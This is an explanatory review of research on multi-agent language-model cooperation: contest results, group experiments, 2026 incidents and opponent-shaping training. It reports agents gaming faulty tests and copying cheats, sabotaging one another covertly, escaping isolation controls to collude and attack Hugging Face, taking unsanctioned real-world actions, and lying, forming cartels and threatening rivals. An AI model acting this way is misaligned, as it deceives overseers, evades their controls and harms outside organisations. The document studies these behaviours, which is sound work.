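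Because scenarios differed in difficulty, the organisers ranked agents with *Elo*, a rating system from chess that uses only wins and losses between pairs. In its standard form, the chance that agent A beats agent B depends on the gap between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two agents with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and an agent rated 100 points above its opponent has a 64% chance. The five top-rated entries then played a final round against one another and one of the organisers' own agents, the "rational agent". Ratings in the table are comparable only within a column.

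| Agent | First round | Final round |
|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 | 1561 |
| fluffyagent_v16 | 1577 | 1538 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion_agent | 1562 | 1533 |
| super_agent | 1566 | 1476 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 |
| In2AI Megamind | 1588 | 1433 |

Doing well against the organisers' characters did not reliably predict doing well against other strong entries. Megamind, which picked a personality to suit its opponents, went from first to last. It had initially led the fifth-placed entry by only 26 points, which corresponds to winning about 54% of the time. Smith and colleagues also ranked the finalists with three voting methods, all of which put Megamind fourth and the baseline last, so Megamind's fall below the baseline may be noise. Every method agreed on the top three, whereas in the first round the eventual winner's place had ranged from 2nd to 13th depending on the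 method.

The number of agents that improved on the baseline also depends on how they are compared. The Cooperative AI Foundation reported in its results post, *Concordia Contest*, that 15 submissions did better than its best ready-made agent, which matches the rational agent's 16th place on Elo. When Smith and colleagues then used a statistical model that allows for differences between scenarios, only five agents were clearly better. The stricter figure is the better guide to whether a scaffold helped, because a small lead on Elo can come from luck. Most of the scaffolds therefore gave no clear advantage over the baseline, and some made the agent worse.

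Because one agent's Elo rating can rise only if another's falls, an entrant also gains by making rivals do badly, which is odd in a contest about cooperation. One team described the contest as a "zero-sum competitive environment" and said its agent manipulated opponents by repeating altered versions of their stated actions.

### Which abilities were missing

Before the contest began, the organisers tagged each substrate with the abilities they expected it to require. They later estimated how each tag affected scores with a *beta regression*, a method for outcomes between 0 and 1. In simplified form, the expected score μ follows

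log(μ / (1 − μ)) = a + b₁t₁ + b₂t₂ + …

where each t is 1 if the scenario has that tag and 0 if not, and a negative b means that scores are lower when the tag is present. The full model also let the effect of each tag differ between agents.

The average agent's expected score fell by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario required any one of persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. In a separate analysis of individual agents, the best entries differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion, and the lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. Discouraging such behaviour matters for safety because, in settings such as a strike, cooperation collapses if nobody responds to free-riders.

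Tagging in advance prevented the organisers from choosing explanations to fit the results, but five substrates are too few to separate eight tags. Only Reality Show is tagged for following conventions, and only Pub Coordination for coordination. A low score in the pub scenarios could therefore come from trouble with coordination or from anything else about those scenarios. The evidence on persuasion has a similar weakness, since every substrate except Haggling requires it. These results justify testing the abilities separately, but they do not establish that agents lack them.

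### One small model and 14 scenarios

Using a single fixed model made the contest fair, but it limits what can be concluded about language-model agents in general. Smith and colleagues report that Gemma sometimes failed to produce relevant output. In a survey of 20 teams, entrants complained that their agents said one thing and did another. A low score could therefore reflect either poor cooperation or a small model losing track of the conversation. Gemma 2 dates from 2024 and was far from the most capable model even then, so the average score of 0.426 does not show what current agents can do.

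The final also used only 14 hidden scenarios, compared with 51 in the Melting Pot contest. Several entrants said their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the low final scores may reflect overfitting to those scenarios rather than a limit on how well language models can cooperate. Overfitting had also been a problem in 2023, which suggests that hiding some scenarios is not enough to prevent it if entrants can tune their agents for weeks on similar ones.

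Running the same 25 scaffolds with a newer model would separate some of these explanations. If scores rose sharply and the ranking changed, much of the original result would have been due to Gemma. This test is feasible because the organisers released the entrants' code and the exact version of the software. *CoopEval*, whose lead author Emanuel Tewolde also entered the Concordia Contest, tested newer models in 2026, but it used payoff games, so it cannot show whether those models would do better in the contest's roles, such as village elder or striking worker.

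### What the move kept and what it lost

The Concordia Contest kept Melting Pot's central idea of testing agents with unfamiliar partners almost unchanged. Melting Pot let agents train in the same world where they were tested, so only the partners were new. The Concordia organisers also changed the time, place and number of players between the public and final scenarios. This is closer to how people use language-model agents, which often face unfamiliar tasks, but it makes it harder to tell whether an agent struggled with its partners or with the setting.

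The agents also stopped learning from reward. In the 2023 Melting Pot contest, most teams started from a reinforcement-learning baseline, and their agents changed their policies in response to reward. In the Concordia Contest, Gemma's parameters stayed fixed, and an agent could adapt only through its memory of the current game. The entrants did most of the learning, by reading logs, rewriting prompts and submitting again. The contest could therefore compare designs for cooperative agents, but unlike the apple-harvesting experiment, it could not show which behaviours a given reward produces. This loss was partial, since the 2023 winner had already beaten every trained agent with hand-written rules.

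The Concordia Contest also lost the exact payoffs of Melting Pot, where ordinary code counts rewards such as apples. An agent's score depended instead on the judgement of two language models, the Game Master and another that scored the outcomes.

Exact payoffs also let researchers prove what rational players could achieve. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes a theorem behind *CoopEval* that guarantees any of its four kinds of rule can sustain an outcome every player strictly prefers to some equilibrium of the original game. Because researchers know that a cooperative equilibrium exists, they can attribute a failure to cooperate to the agents. To prove the same about a conversation over bruised apples, they would first have to reduce it to a game with fixed payoffs.

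## Groups of agents doing computer work: experiments and incidents

In Concordia, a language model narrates what happens after each action. When agents write code and operate computers, ordinary software determines the result, such as whether a program runs or a proposed change conflicts with existing code. Companies already use agents for this work, so findings about it are easier to apply to real products than findings about simulated fruit merchants. By late 2026, researchers had run controlled experiments on groups of such agents, and investigators had published accounts of incidents in which agents worked together against real organisations.

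### Searching for flaws and building a game

Anthropic's August 2026 report, which also describes its pricing game, tested whether agents get more done as a group. Anthropic told 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and real. For comparison, other agents searched assigned parts of the projects without communicating.

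With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), and the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The group therefore found about 10 flaws per million tokens, compared with 3 for the separate agents. But the group could look anywhere, and about half of its flaws were outside the core code that the separate agents had to search. Without those flaws, the group's rate falls to about 5, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable. A fair test would give both the same budget and code.

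The group and the separate agents found only 12 of the same flaws, and the group missed nine that the separate agents found. Members of the group built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which may explain why the two sets of results differed so much.

A group can easily divide up a search because one agent's oversight does not spoil another's work. Writing a large program is harder to share, since each part has to fit the rest. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for the web, and tracked how many of their proposed changes were merged into the main codebase. It also measured *code sharing*. An agent's score for one file is the proportion that other agents wrote, and its overall score is the average across files, weighted by its own share of each file. For example, an agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another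 scores 0.18.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same files but got few changes accepted. In groups of 80, they proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively and left most of them unfinished, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, but the typical agent kept almost entirely to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with a fair amount of file sharing. The acceptance rate alone would therefore overstate how well Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents cooperated, because they mostly avoided the need to.

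The games were bad whichever model built them. Assigning roles to the agents, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference.

### When every copy makes the same choice

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 copies of one model started work at the same time, and 18 of them named their code branch "mvp-game-loop", although nothing in the task required that name.

Agents may cause harm when they all make the same mistake. In one experiment, agents had to run jobs on a system with limited capacity and could coordinate only through that system. They wrote programs that requested a turn 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. One agent doing this would have been a nuisance, but the group made the system almost useless. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where agents could talk to each other, they all settled on the same strategy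 and defected at the same moment, which lowered everyone's score.

Anthropic presents these as examples and does not say how often such things happened across all its runs. It expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different histories and come from different companies.

### Decisions with split information

People in groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows and neglect what only one member knows. Psychologists test this with a *hidden profile*. Suppose four managers are choosing between two candidates. All four know the same three points in favour of Ann. Four points favour Bea, but each manager knows only one of them, and each knows a different one. Every manager initially prefers Ann, though the full evidence favours Bea.

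Anthropic gave groups of four agents decisions of this kind about hiring, investment and property, with 400 episodes per model. A majority chose the better option about 85% of the time in groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents, but only 17–36% of the time in groups of the other models. Four agents voting at random would do so 31% of the time, since a two-two tie does not count as a majority. Discussion therefore helped most models little or not at all.

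As a control, Anthropic gave all the facts to a single agent, which chose correctly nearly every time, so the models could weigh the evidence. The groups failed because agents did not share what they alone knew, or did not argue for it once the others seemed to agree with each other.

In another test, an agent chose between routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied, and could identify the liar only by noticing contradictions. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Agents have to trust a lone dissenter to solve a hidden profile but distrust one to catch this liar, so making a model generally more or less trusting would improve one result and worsen the other.

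### Three agents with incompatible tasks

Anthropic had seen agents interfere with each other in real use, so it built an experiment to study the problem. It told three copies of a model, all working on the same machine, to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None had information about the other two. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours.

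All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage one another's work and protect their own, sometimes disguising their actions. This is conflict in Hammond and colleagues' terms, because nobody gets a working program if the fighting never stops.

Anthropic sorted the endings into four types: force (one agent shut the others out), passivity (all but one stopped taking part), truce (all three agreed on a solution), and no settlement. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, and 98% of the Mythos 5 episodes ended in a truce.

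That 98% describes only how the episodes ended. In some Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 episodes, one agent won by force and later reversed what it had done, but by then a company would have suffered the damage. A truce may also fail the users. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to hold a performance contest between their versions, and the losers abandoned their instructions. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. Other agents cleaned up and asked for a human to intervene, which is better when only the users can decide which instruction takes priority.

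The experiment shows that agents can start sabotage without being asked to, but not why. The agents had incompatible tasks and did not know that the others existed, and either could be the cause. Anthropic could separate the two by telling some groups at the outset that other agents on the same machine might have different instructions.

### How a control separates the team from the prompt

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments on cheating by coding agents, with designs and predictions fixed in advance. The experiments used many control conditions, which are comparisons where everything stays the same except the suspected cause.

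Every agent in the main experiments received a programming problem with one faulty test, so correct code always failed. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test, for example by writing a program that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

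GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams of 4 or 16, 33% of agents (133 of 408) cheated in the first round. Team members could read a record of their teammates' earlier work, but it was empty in the first round, so they had no cheat to copy. Being on a team seems to have made the agents less honest.

However, only the teams' instructions included a sentence stating that the system would label code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Either that sentence or working in a team could therefore explain the gap. Vaid's third experiment gave the sentence to lone agents and removed it from the teams' instructions.

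| Agents that cheated, with no example to copy | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 7% | 44% (30 of 68) |
| In a team | 6% (4 of 68) | 33% (133 of 408) |

Adding the sentence to the prompt raises cheating by 37 percentage points among lone agents and by 27 points in teams. Teams cheat about as much as lone agents without the sentence and slightly less with it. The smaller differences mean little because the figures come from three experiments that did not all use the same problems, but it is clear that the prompt, not the team, caused the extra cheating in the first round.

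A later experiment supports this. With an empty record, none of 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 did. Vaid calls the first-round cheating spontaneous, which is fair in the sense that no agent had seen any cheating. But a lone agent with the same instructions cheats at least as often.

In many multi-agent experiments, researchers could mistake the effect of added text for the effect of the group. To put a language-model agent in a group, they nearly always have to add text about teammates, channels and rules, and this text can change behaviour on its own. In the apple game, by contrast, Perolat and colleagues could change the number of reinforcement-learning agents without explaining anything to them.

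### What agents copy from one another

Once teammates' work appeared in the record, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Part of this gap could arise because some problems are easier to cheat on, which makes an agent more likely both to see a cheat and to commit one. Vaid therefore also planted records with different numbers of accepted cheats.

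| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

A single example produced most of the effect. Claude Opus 5.5, however, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This resistance to imitation may not hold for other Claude models, since Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

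A cheat in the record gives an agent a working method and shows that the system accepted it and that a teammate used it. Vaid varied these separately. All 84 agents copied the cheat when the record attributed it to a teammate, and 72 of 84 copied it when the record attributed it to the agent's own earlier attempt, so most of the effect does not require a teammate.

Official approval had a larger influence. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Rejection helped, but agents could still see the method in the record. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

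The effect can carry over to another task. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem given in the same conversation with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. The difference was much smaller when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes (39% compared with 32%). Starting a new conversation may therefore be an easy safeguard.

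### One cheat in a network of 256

To test how far cheating would spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents submitted honest code, and the record did not label any code as accepted. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

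The 44% and 2% figures are weaker evidence of imitation than the planted records, because Vaid chose only the first cheater's position and the agents determined the rest. Cheating also depended heavily on the problem. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, even though that network also contained a planted cheater. These experiments show that a cheat can spread through a large network, but they do not give a general rate of spread.

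Warnings worked best when they came early. When the planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. In small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted the cheat. Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests, so that an automatic check does not officially approve a cheat.

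These experiments used released models with no special training, but all the tasks were programming problems that an honest agent could not pass. Most of the experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna and began with a cheat that Vaid had planted. How often a first cheat appears in ordinary work is still unknown.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in internal cybersecurity tests got around the controls meant to isolate them and communicated with one another. They also broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot".

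The same month, agents in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent publicly offered to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents used what it had left behind. The institute found no resulting real-world harm.

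Both organisations had switched off some of the safeguards that protect released products, in order to see what the models could do.

### Which of the four lessons the facts support

Anderson, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, draws four lessons from these two incidents and a third that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. In the third incident, hackers split an espionage campaign into tasks that looked harmless and gave them to separate Claude agents.

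Anderson's first lesson is that safety often does not carry over from individual agents to groups. The espionage case supports this well, because each agent's work looked acceptable and the harm came from combining it. The OpenAI incident suggests that a group's abilities can also differ from those of its members. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest.

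It is less certain that the group made its members behave worse. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 communicated, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Anderson points out that an agent would probably not have found the others unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The agents that joined may therefore have been the worst-behaved to begin with. Vaid could rule out this explanation by choosing which agents saw a cheat, but nobody assigned OpenAI's agents to the group.

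The second lesson is that many copies of a model may go wrong together. Anthropic's experiments on identical choices make this plausible, and the number of agents in the OpenAI incident is consistent with it. However, the copies did not all act alike. Anderson wrote that there was no evidence of any agent trying to stop the attack, but an OpenAI account published the same day describes agents that refused to take part and some that acted to block a transfer of private data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs in the UK test.

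Agents can also fail together without influencing one another, because they face the same problem. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed. In some of the UK runs, a faulty prompt made success within the rules look impossible. Vaid's agents also faced a test that legitimate code could not pass. Tasks that are or seem impossible are therefore a likely shared cause, but not the only one, since some agents in the UK test broke the rules even when they had what they needed to succeed.

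Anderson's third lesson is that groups of rogue agents will tend towards more ambitious goals. Anderson argues that an agent with a large goal has more reason to recruit others, and that groups which survive attempts to remove them will be the most persistent. This lesson has the least support of the four, and Anderson calls the evidence from the OpenAI incident mixed, since the agents' methods escalated but their goal stayed small. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. The agents were also wrong about the scoring and could have passed without the attack.

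The fourth lesson is that developers will find it hard to prevent miscoordination, conflict and collusion all at once. The three agents with incompatible tasks followed their own instructions too rigidly. Some of OpenAI's agents abandoned theirs too easily, and one stopped questioning an unauthorised action when another agent told it to go ahead. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training agents to work together.

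The best evidence for this tension is a change in training that Anderson describes. After Anthropic trained a Claude model to do business tasks and resist hostile agents, the model lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business contest. When Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. The comparison is imperfect because successive models differ in many ways, but it is cleaner than any the three incidents offer.

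### AI Village

Most of the experiments lasted hours or less, and the incidents came to light only after something had gone badly wrong. AI Village, run by the research initiative AI Digest, lets outsiders watch agents from several companies over months of ordinary activity. It began with four agents running two hours a day and has grown to 27 running eight hours a day. Each agent has its own computer, and they share a group chat. They spend one to three weeks on each goal, such as raising money for charity or reducing poverty.

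Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, reports on the project as an outside observer and calls it "closer to a field site" than a controlled experiment. Many of the failures involve memory. After every 40 actions, an agent writes down what to remember, and condenses its notes when they grow too long. This process preserves the agent's conclusions more often than its doubts about them.

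During the poverty project, the agents built a tool that checks which benefits a person can claim and offered it to the charity Heifer International. The charity sent a polite refusal, which was probably automatic. The agents recorded the reply as evidence that the tool was useful and repeated this in later messages. By the end, they were telling other organisations that Heifer was using the tool to check more than 100 million people. The false claim could have developed without any agent deliberately lying, and a one-hour test would not have revealed it.

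Agents can also give more weight to their agreement with each other than to correction by people. The agents once spent a day looking for a document that one or more of them had made up. When humans told them it did not exist, the agents thought the humans were trying to deceive them, and a later history of the Village praised them for trusting their shared experience. The hidden-profile groups made a similar error when they treated a shared opinion as better evidence than it was.

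Kozobarich gives no rates, and memorable failures are more likely to appear in an article than uneventful days. The Village also has no control group. Its membership, models and goals keep changing, and its organisers sometimes step in, for example by adding automatic reminders for idle agents. Researchers could use it to form hypotheses. To test the role of memory in the Heifer story, they could run the same project with two sets of teams and let only one set reread the original email.

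### What incidents leave out

Incidents become known only if somebody detects and discloses them, so unlike experiments, which record every agent, they don't show how many agents behaved well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of how incidents were found. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems. It had missed a fourth, which it discovered while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

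Four cases in 481 million transcripts is not a meaningful rate of such incidents, because many of the transcripts came from work in which an agent had no opportunity to attack anyone. All four cases came from tests that one outside partner had built, where a set-up mistake connected Claude to the internet while it was told that it was in a simulation. Calculating a meaningful rate would require the number of agents that had a similar opportunity, which companies seldom know or publish.

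Outside investigators also depend on what the company provides. Wijk and colleagues, from METR and the research organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI decided which dates they could examine and had the right to remove non-public information. They say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Some of the agents' activity was missing from the data, and the rest was so large that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their count of about 1,200 agents is still much better evidence than a company's account alone. However, they could not check OpenAI's explanation of how training had contributed, which was outside their remit.

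Turning an incident into an experiment can fill some of these gaps. OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure under the conditions of the July incident, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the scaffold and instructions of the company's released products. This is good evidence that the test conditions contributed to the incident, though it comes from the company with the most to gain from that explanation.

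*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the UK incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

A similar replay could test whether being in a group made OpenAI's agents behave worse. Researchers would give many copies of a model the same impossible task in a sealed environment and let a randomly chosen half read messages from agents that had already begun to cheat. If the other half cheated just as often, that would suggest the task and the model caused the cheating, rather than the influence of other agents.

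## The return of reinforcement learning in training language models to interact

Most experiments on language-model agents have tested models whose parameters stay fixed. But researchers and AI companies have begun to train language models by having them interact, which brings back the methods and problems of multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL).

Work on small networks has also continued. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (October 2026) still uses the sequential social dilemmas that Leibo and colleagues defined in 2017. Reinforcement learning therefore continued after the shift to language models, which mainly changed what researchers train.

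### Why independent learners stop cooperating

The core problem appears in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose Alice cooperates with probability p and Bob with probability q. Alice's expected payoff is

V = 3pq + 0·p(1 − q) + 5(1 − p)q + 1·(1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p + 4q − pq

The slope of this payoff in p, which shows what Alice gains by cooperating slightly more, is

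∂V/∂p = −(1 + q)

Since q lies between 0 and 1, the slope is always between −2 and −1. Alice therefore gains by cooperating less, whatever Bob does. Many reinforcement-learning methods estimate this slope from experience and adjust the policy in the direction that raises reward, so they make Alice cooperate less at every step. Bob's slope is −(1 + p), so he also learns to cooperate less.

If both start at 0.9, each expects 2.89 points. Alice would get 3.08 if she alone dropped to 0.8, but when both drop, each gets 2.76. They end up at 1 point each, although every step improved the player's own score given what the other was doing at the time. Each learner treats the other as a fixed part of the environment, even though the other is also changing. Researchers call this problem *non-stationarity*.

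One solution is to reward both players for their total payoff, which is 2 + 3p + 3q − 2pq. Its slope in p is 3 − 2q, which is never below 1, and the same holds for q by symmetry, so both learn to cooperate. But this requires one developer to control both players' rewards. Rewarding the total also gives a player no reason to stop cooperating with a partner who exploits it.

### How opponent shaping changes the update

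Alice's payoff depends more on Bob's behaviour than on her own. The slope of her payoff in q is 4 − p, which is at least 3, so she would benefit greatly if she could influence what Bob learns. *Opponent shaping* is a family of methods for influencing what other agents learn. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced the first, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), in 2018.

An ordinary learner estimates how its payoff changes with its own policy, holding the other player's policy fixed. A LOLA learner also predicts the other player's next learning step. If Alice is a LOLA learner with policy p and Bob has policy q, she improves her payoff V(p, q + Δq) instead of V(p, q), where Δq is Bob's predicted step and depends on p.

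This does not help in the one-shot game. If Bob's learning rate is η, his predicted step is −η(1 + p), and Alice's slope becomes −(1 + q) − η(3 − 2p). The slope is more negative than before because Bob gains more from defecting when Alice cooperates.

Repeated play changes the calculation because Alice can respond to what Bob did. Suppose she plays *tit-for-tat*, which means copying Bob's previous move. Cooperating still costs Bob 1 + p now, but it makes Alice cooperate in the next round, which is worth 4 − q to him. If each round counts γ times as much as the one before, Bob's slope becomes

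−(1 + p) + γ(4 − q)

With γ = 0.9, the second term is at least 2.7 and the first is never below −2, so the slope is positive. Even an ordinary learner will therefore learn to cooperate with a tit-for-tat player. A LOLA learner can take this effect into account, so it has an incentive to play tit-for-tat itself. LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

LOLA is impractical for language models because the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters. Training a model with a million times as many parameters would take a trillion times as much computation. Juan Duque and colleagues' later method, *Advantage Alignment*, avoids most of this computation by changing one term in an ordinary reinforcement learning update.

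The *advantage* of an action is how much better it turns out than the agent's average result from the same situation. Ordinary training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces Alice's advantage with

A(Alice, now) + βγ × A(Bob, now) × [discounted sum of Alice's past advantages]

where β sets the weight of the added term. Suppose an action costs Alice 1 and helps Bob by 3, with β at 0.5 and γ at 0.9. If Alice's past advantages add up to 2, the result is −1 + 0.45 × 3 × 2 = 1.7, so training makes the helpful action more likely. If they add up to −2, the result is −3.7 and the action becomes less likely. Alice therefore learns to help Bob when the game has gone well for her and to stop when it has gone badly. For larger groups, *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version that adds up this term over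 all the other agents.

The formula includes Bob's advantage, so whoever trains Alice has to know or estimate Bob's rewards. This is easy when one developer trains both players, but much harder when Bob belongs to another company.

### Cooperative models that learned to be greedy

In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues saw no real transfer of opponent shaping to language models. That November, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) provided an example in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They first asked whether ordinary reinforcement learning would make language models defect, as it does with small networks. Language models often start out cooperative, so it was possible that they would not.

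They trained open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three games of ten rounds each:

- In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt called the actions A and B and did not name the game.
- In Split No-Comm, two players divided hats, books and balls without talking. Each type of item was worth 1 or 10 to a player, and both could see all the values.
- In Trust-and-Split, they divided ten coins. Each player had a private rock-paper-scissors hand, and the coins were worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. Each player could send one message before proposing how many coins to keep.

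If the proposals in a splitting game add up to more than is available, the players get shares in proportion to what they asked for. In Trust-and-Split, the two players' combined score is highest if the one with the winning hand takes everything. A greedy player always asks for all ten coins. Since each player has the winning hand about half the time, these rules give the row player the following average points per round.

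| | Partner cooperates | Partner is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 50 | 25 |
| **Player is greedy** | 52.5 | 27.5 |

A greedy player gains only 2.5 points, while the partner loses 25. The game is still a social dilemma, and the gradient points towards greed.

One model played both sides of each game and learned from each side's own reward. The training method compared each game with others that had the same random set-up and reinforced the actions that led to better results. All the models ended up playing greedily in all three games. In Trust-and-Split, the two players honestly told each other their hands and then both asked for all the coins.

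The models were not all cooperative to begin with. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every model started above the greedy payoff and drifted down to it. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly scored above the greedy payoff before their scores collapsed, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and went straight to greedy play. The evidence that training destroyed existing cooperation is therefore strongest for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

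### What Advantage Alignment achieved

Piche and colleagues then trained models with Advantage Alignment. In half the games, each model played with an earlier version of itself, because a model that plays only with its current version can get stuck in mutual defection.

They compared the resulting agents with players that always cooperated or always defected. In the first two games, these players followed fixed rules. Trust-and-Split requires conversation, so the researchers trained the cooperators on the total reward and the defectors on their own reward. The cooperators earned the maximum when they played each other, but defectors easily exploited them, as the slopes for the total payoff would suggest.

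The Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with themselves and with cooperators, and lost little to defectors. They learned tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where their main loss against a defector came from cooperating in the first round. In Split No-Comm, they got about 86% of the full benefit of cooperation and learned something closer to grim trigger, often refusing to cooperate again after a single defection. This strategy could work poorly in real use, where an agent may mistake an accident for a defection.

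Another test was whether a new agent could learn to exploit a fixed partner in Trust-and-Split. Against GPT-5 nano, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters began to succeed after about 150 training steps. It sometimes misstated which hand beat which, and GPT-5 nano accepted the false claim. GPT-5 nano almost never cooperated in Affonso's payoff games, so a tendency to defect evidently does not protect a model from deception. When the fixed partner was an Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate because it could not earn more by exploiting its partner.

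These last results have limits. The researchers ran the GPT-5 nano experiment only once because of its cost, and they used a small model with low reasoning effort, so it is weak evidence about the most capable models. Advantage Alignment reached high joint rewards in six of eight training runs, and the exploitation test used only those six. All the games had two players, and the researchers tested the agents in the same games they used for training. It is unknown whether an agent that learns tit-for-tat in a game with coins would also reciprocate when it shares a server with another agent.

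The finding about ordinary training is stronger because it appeared across three model families and three games. It shows that a developer can unintentionally produce selfish agents just by rewarding each agent for its own results in a social dilemma.

### One reward for a team

Many companies want agents that work together for one user. The developer can then give all the agents a single reward, which removes the conflict of interest between them. *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) treats collaboration between language models this way. Each agent sees only its own prompt and history, and all the agents receive the same reward for their combined output.

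Their method, MAGRPO, has the team attempt a task several times and calculates

advantage of an attempt = its reward − the average reward of all the attempts

If four attempts earn rewards of 1, 2, 2 and 3, the average is 2 and the last attempt has an advantage of 1. Training then makes both agents' responses in that attempt more likely, even if only one of them was good. Working out which agent deserves the reward is the *credit assignment* problem. MAGRPO does not solve this problem for a single attempt. It relies on useful responses appearing more often in good attempts than in bad ones.

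In the programming experiment, one Qwen2.5-Coder model with 3 billion parameters wrote a helper function while another wrote the main function, without seeing the helper's code. The reward depended on correct structure, valid syntax and passing tests, with a bonus if the main function made proper use of the helper. Some of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, a standard test set, are too simple to divide between two agents, so Liu and colleagues also built CoopHumanEval from problems worth dividing.

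| Method | Tests passed, HumanEval | Tests passed, CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| One 7-billion-parameter model | 64.8% | 63.4% |
| The same model after training | 65.6% | 66.7% |
| Two untrained agents in parallel | 42.5% | 40.1% |
| Two untrained agents in sequence | 56.4% | 55.2% |
| Two untrained agents after one discussion | 41.2% | 41.9% |
| Two agents trained with MAGRPO, one attempt | 61.6% | 71.2% |
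| Two agents trained with MAGRPO, with error reports | 68.4% | 75.0% |

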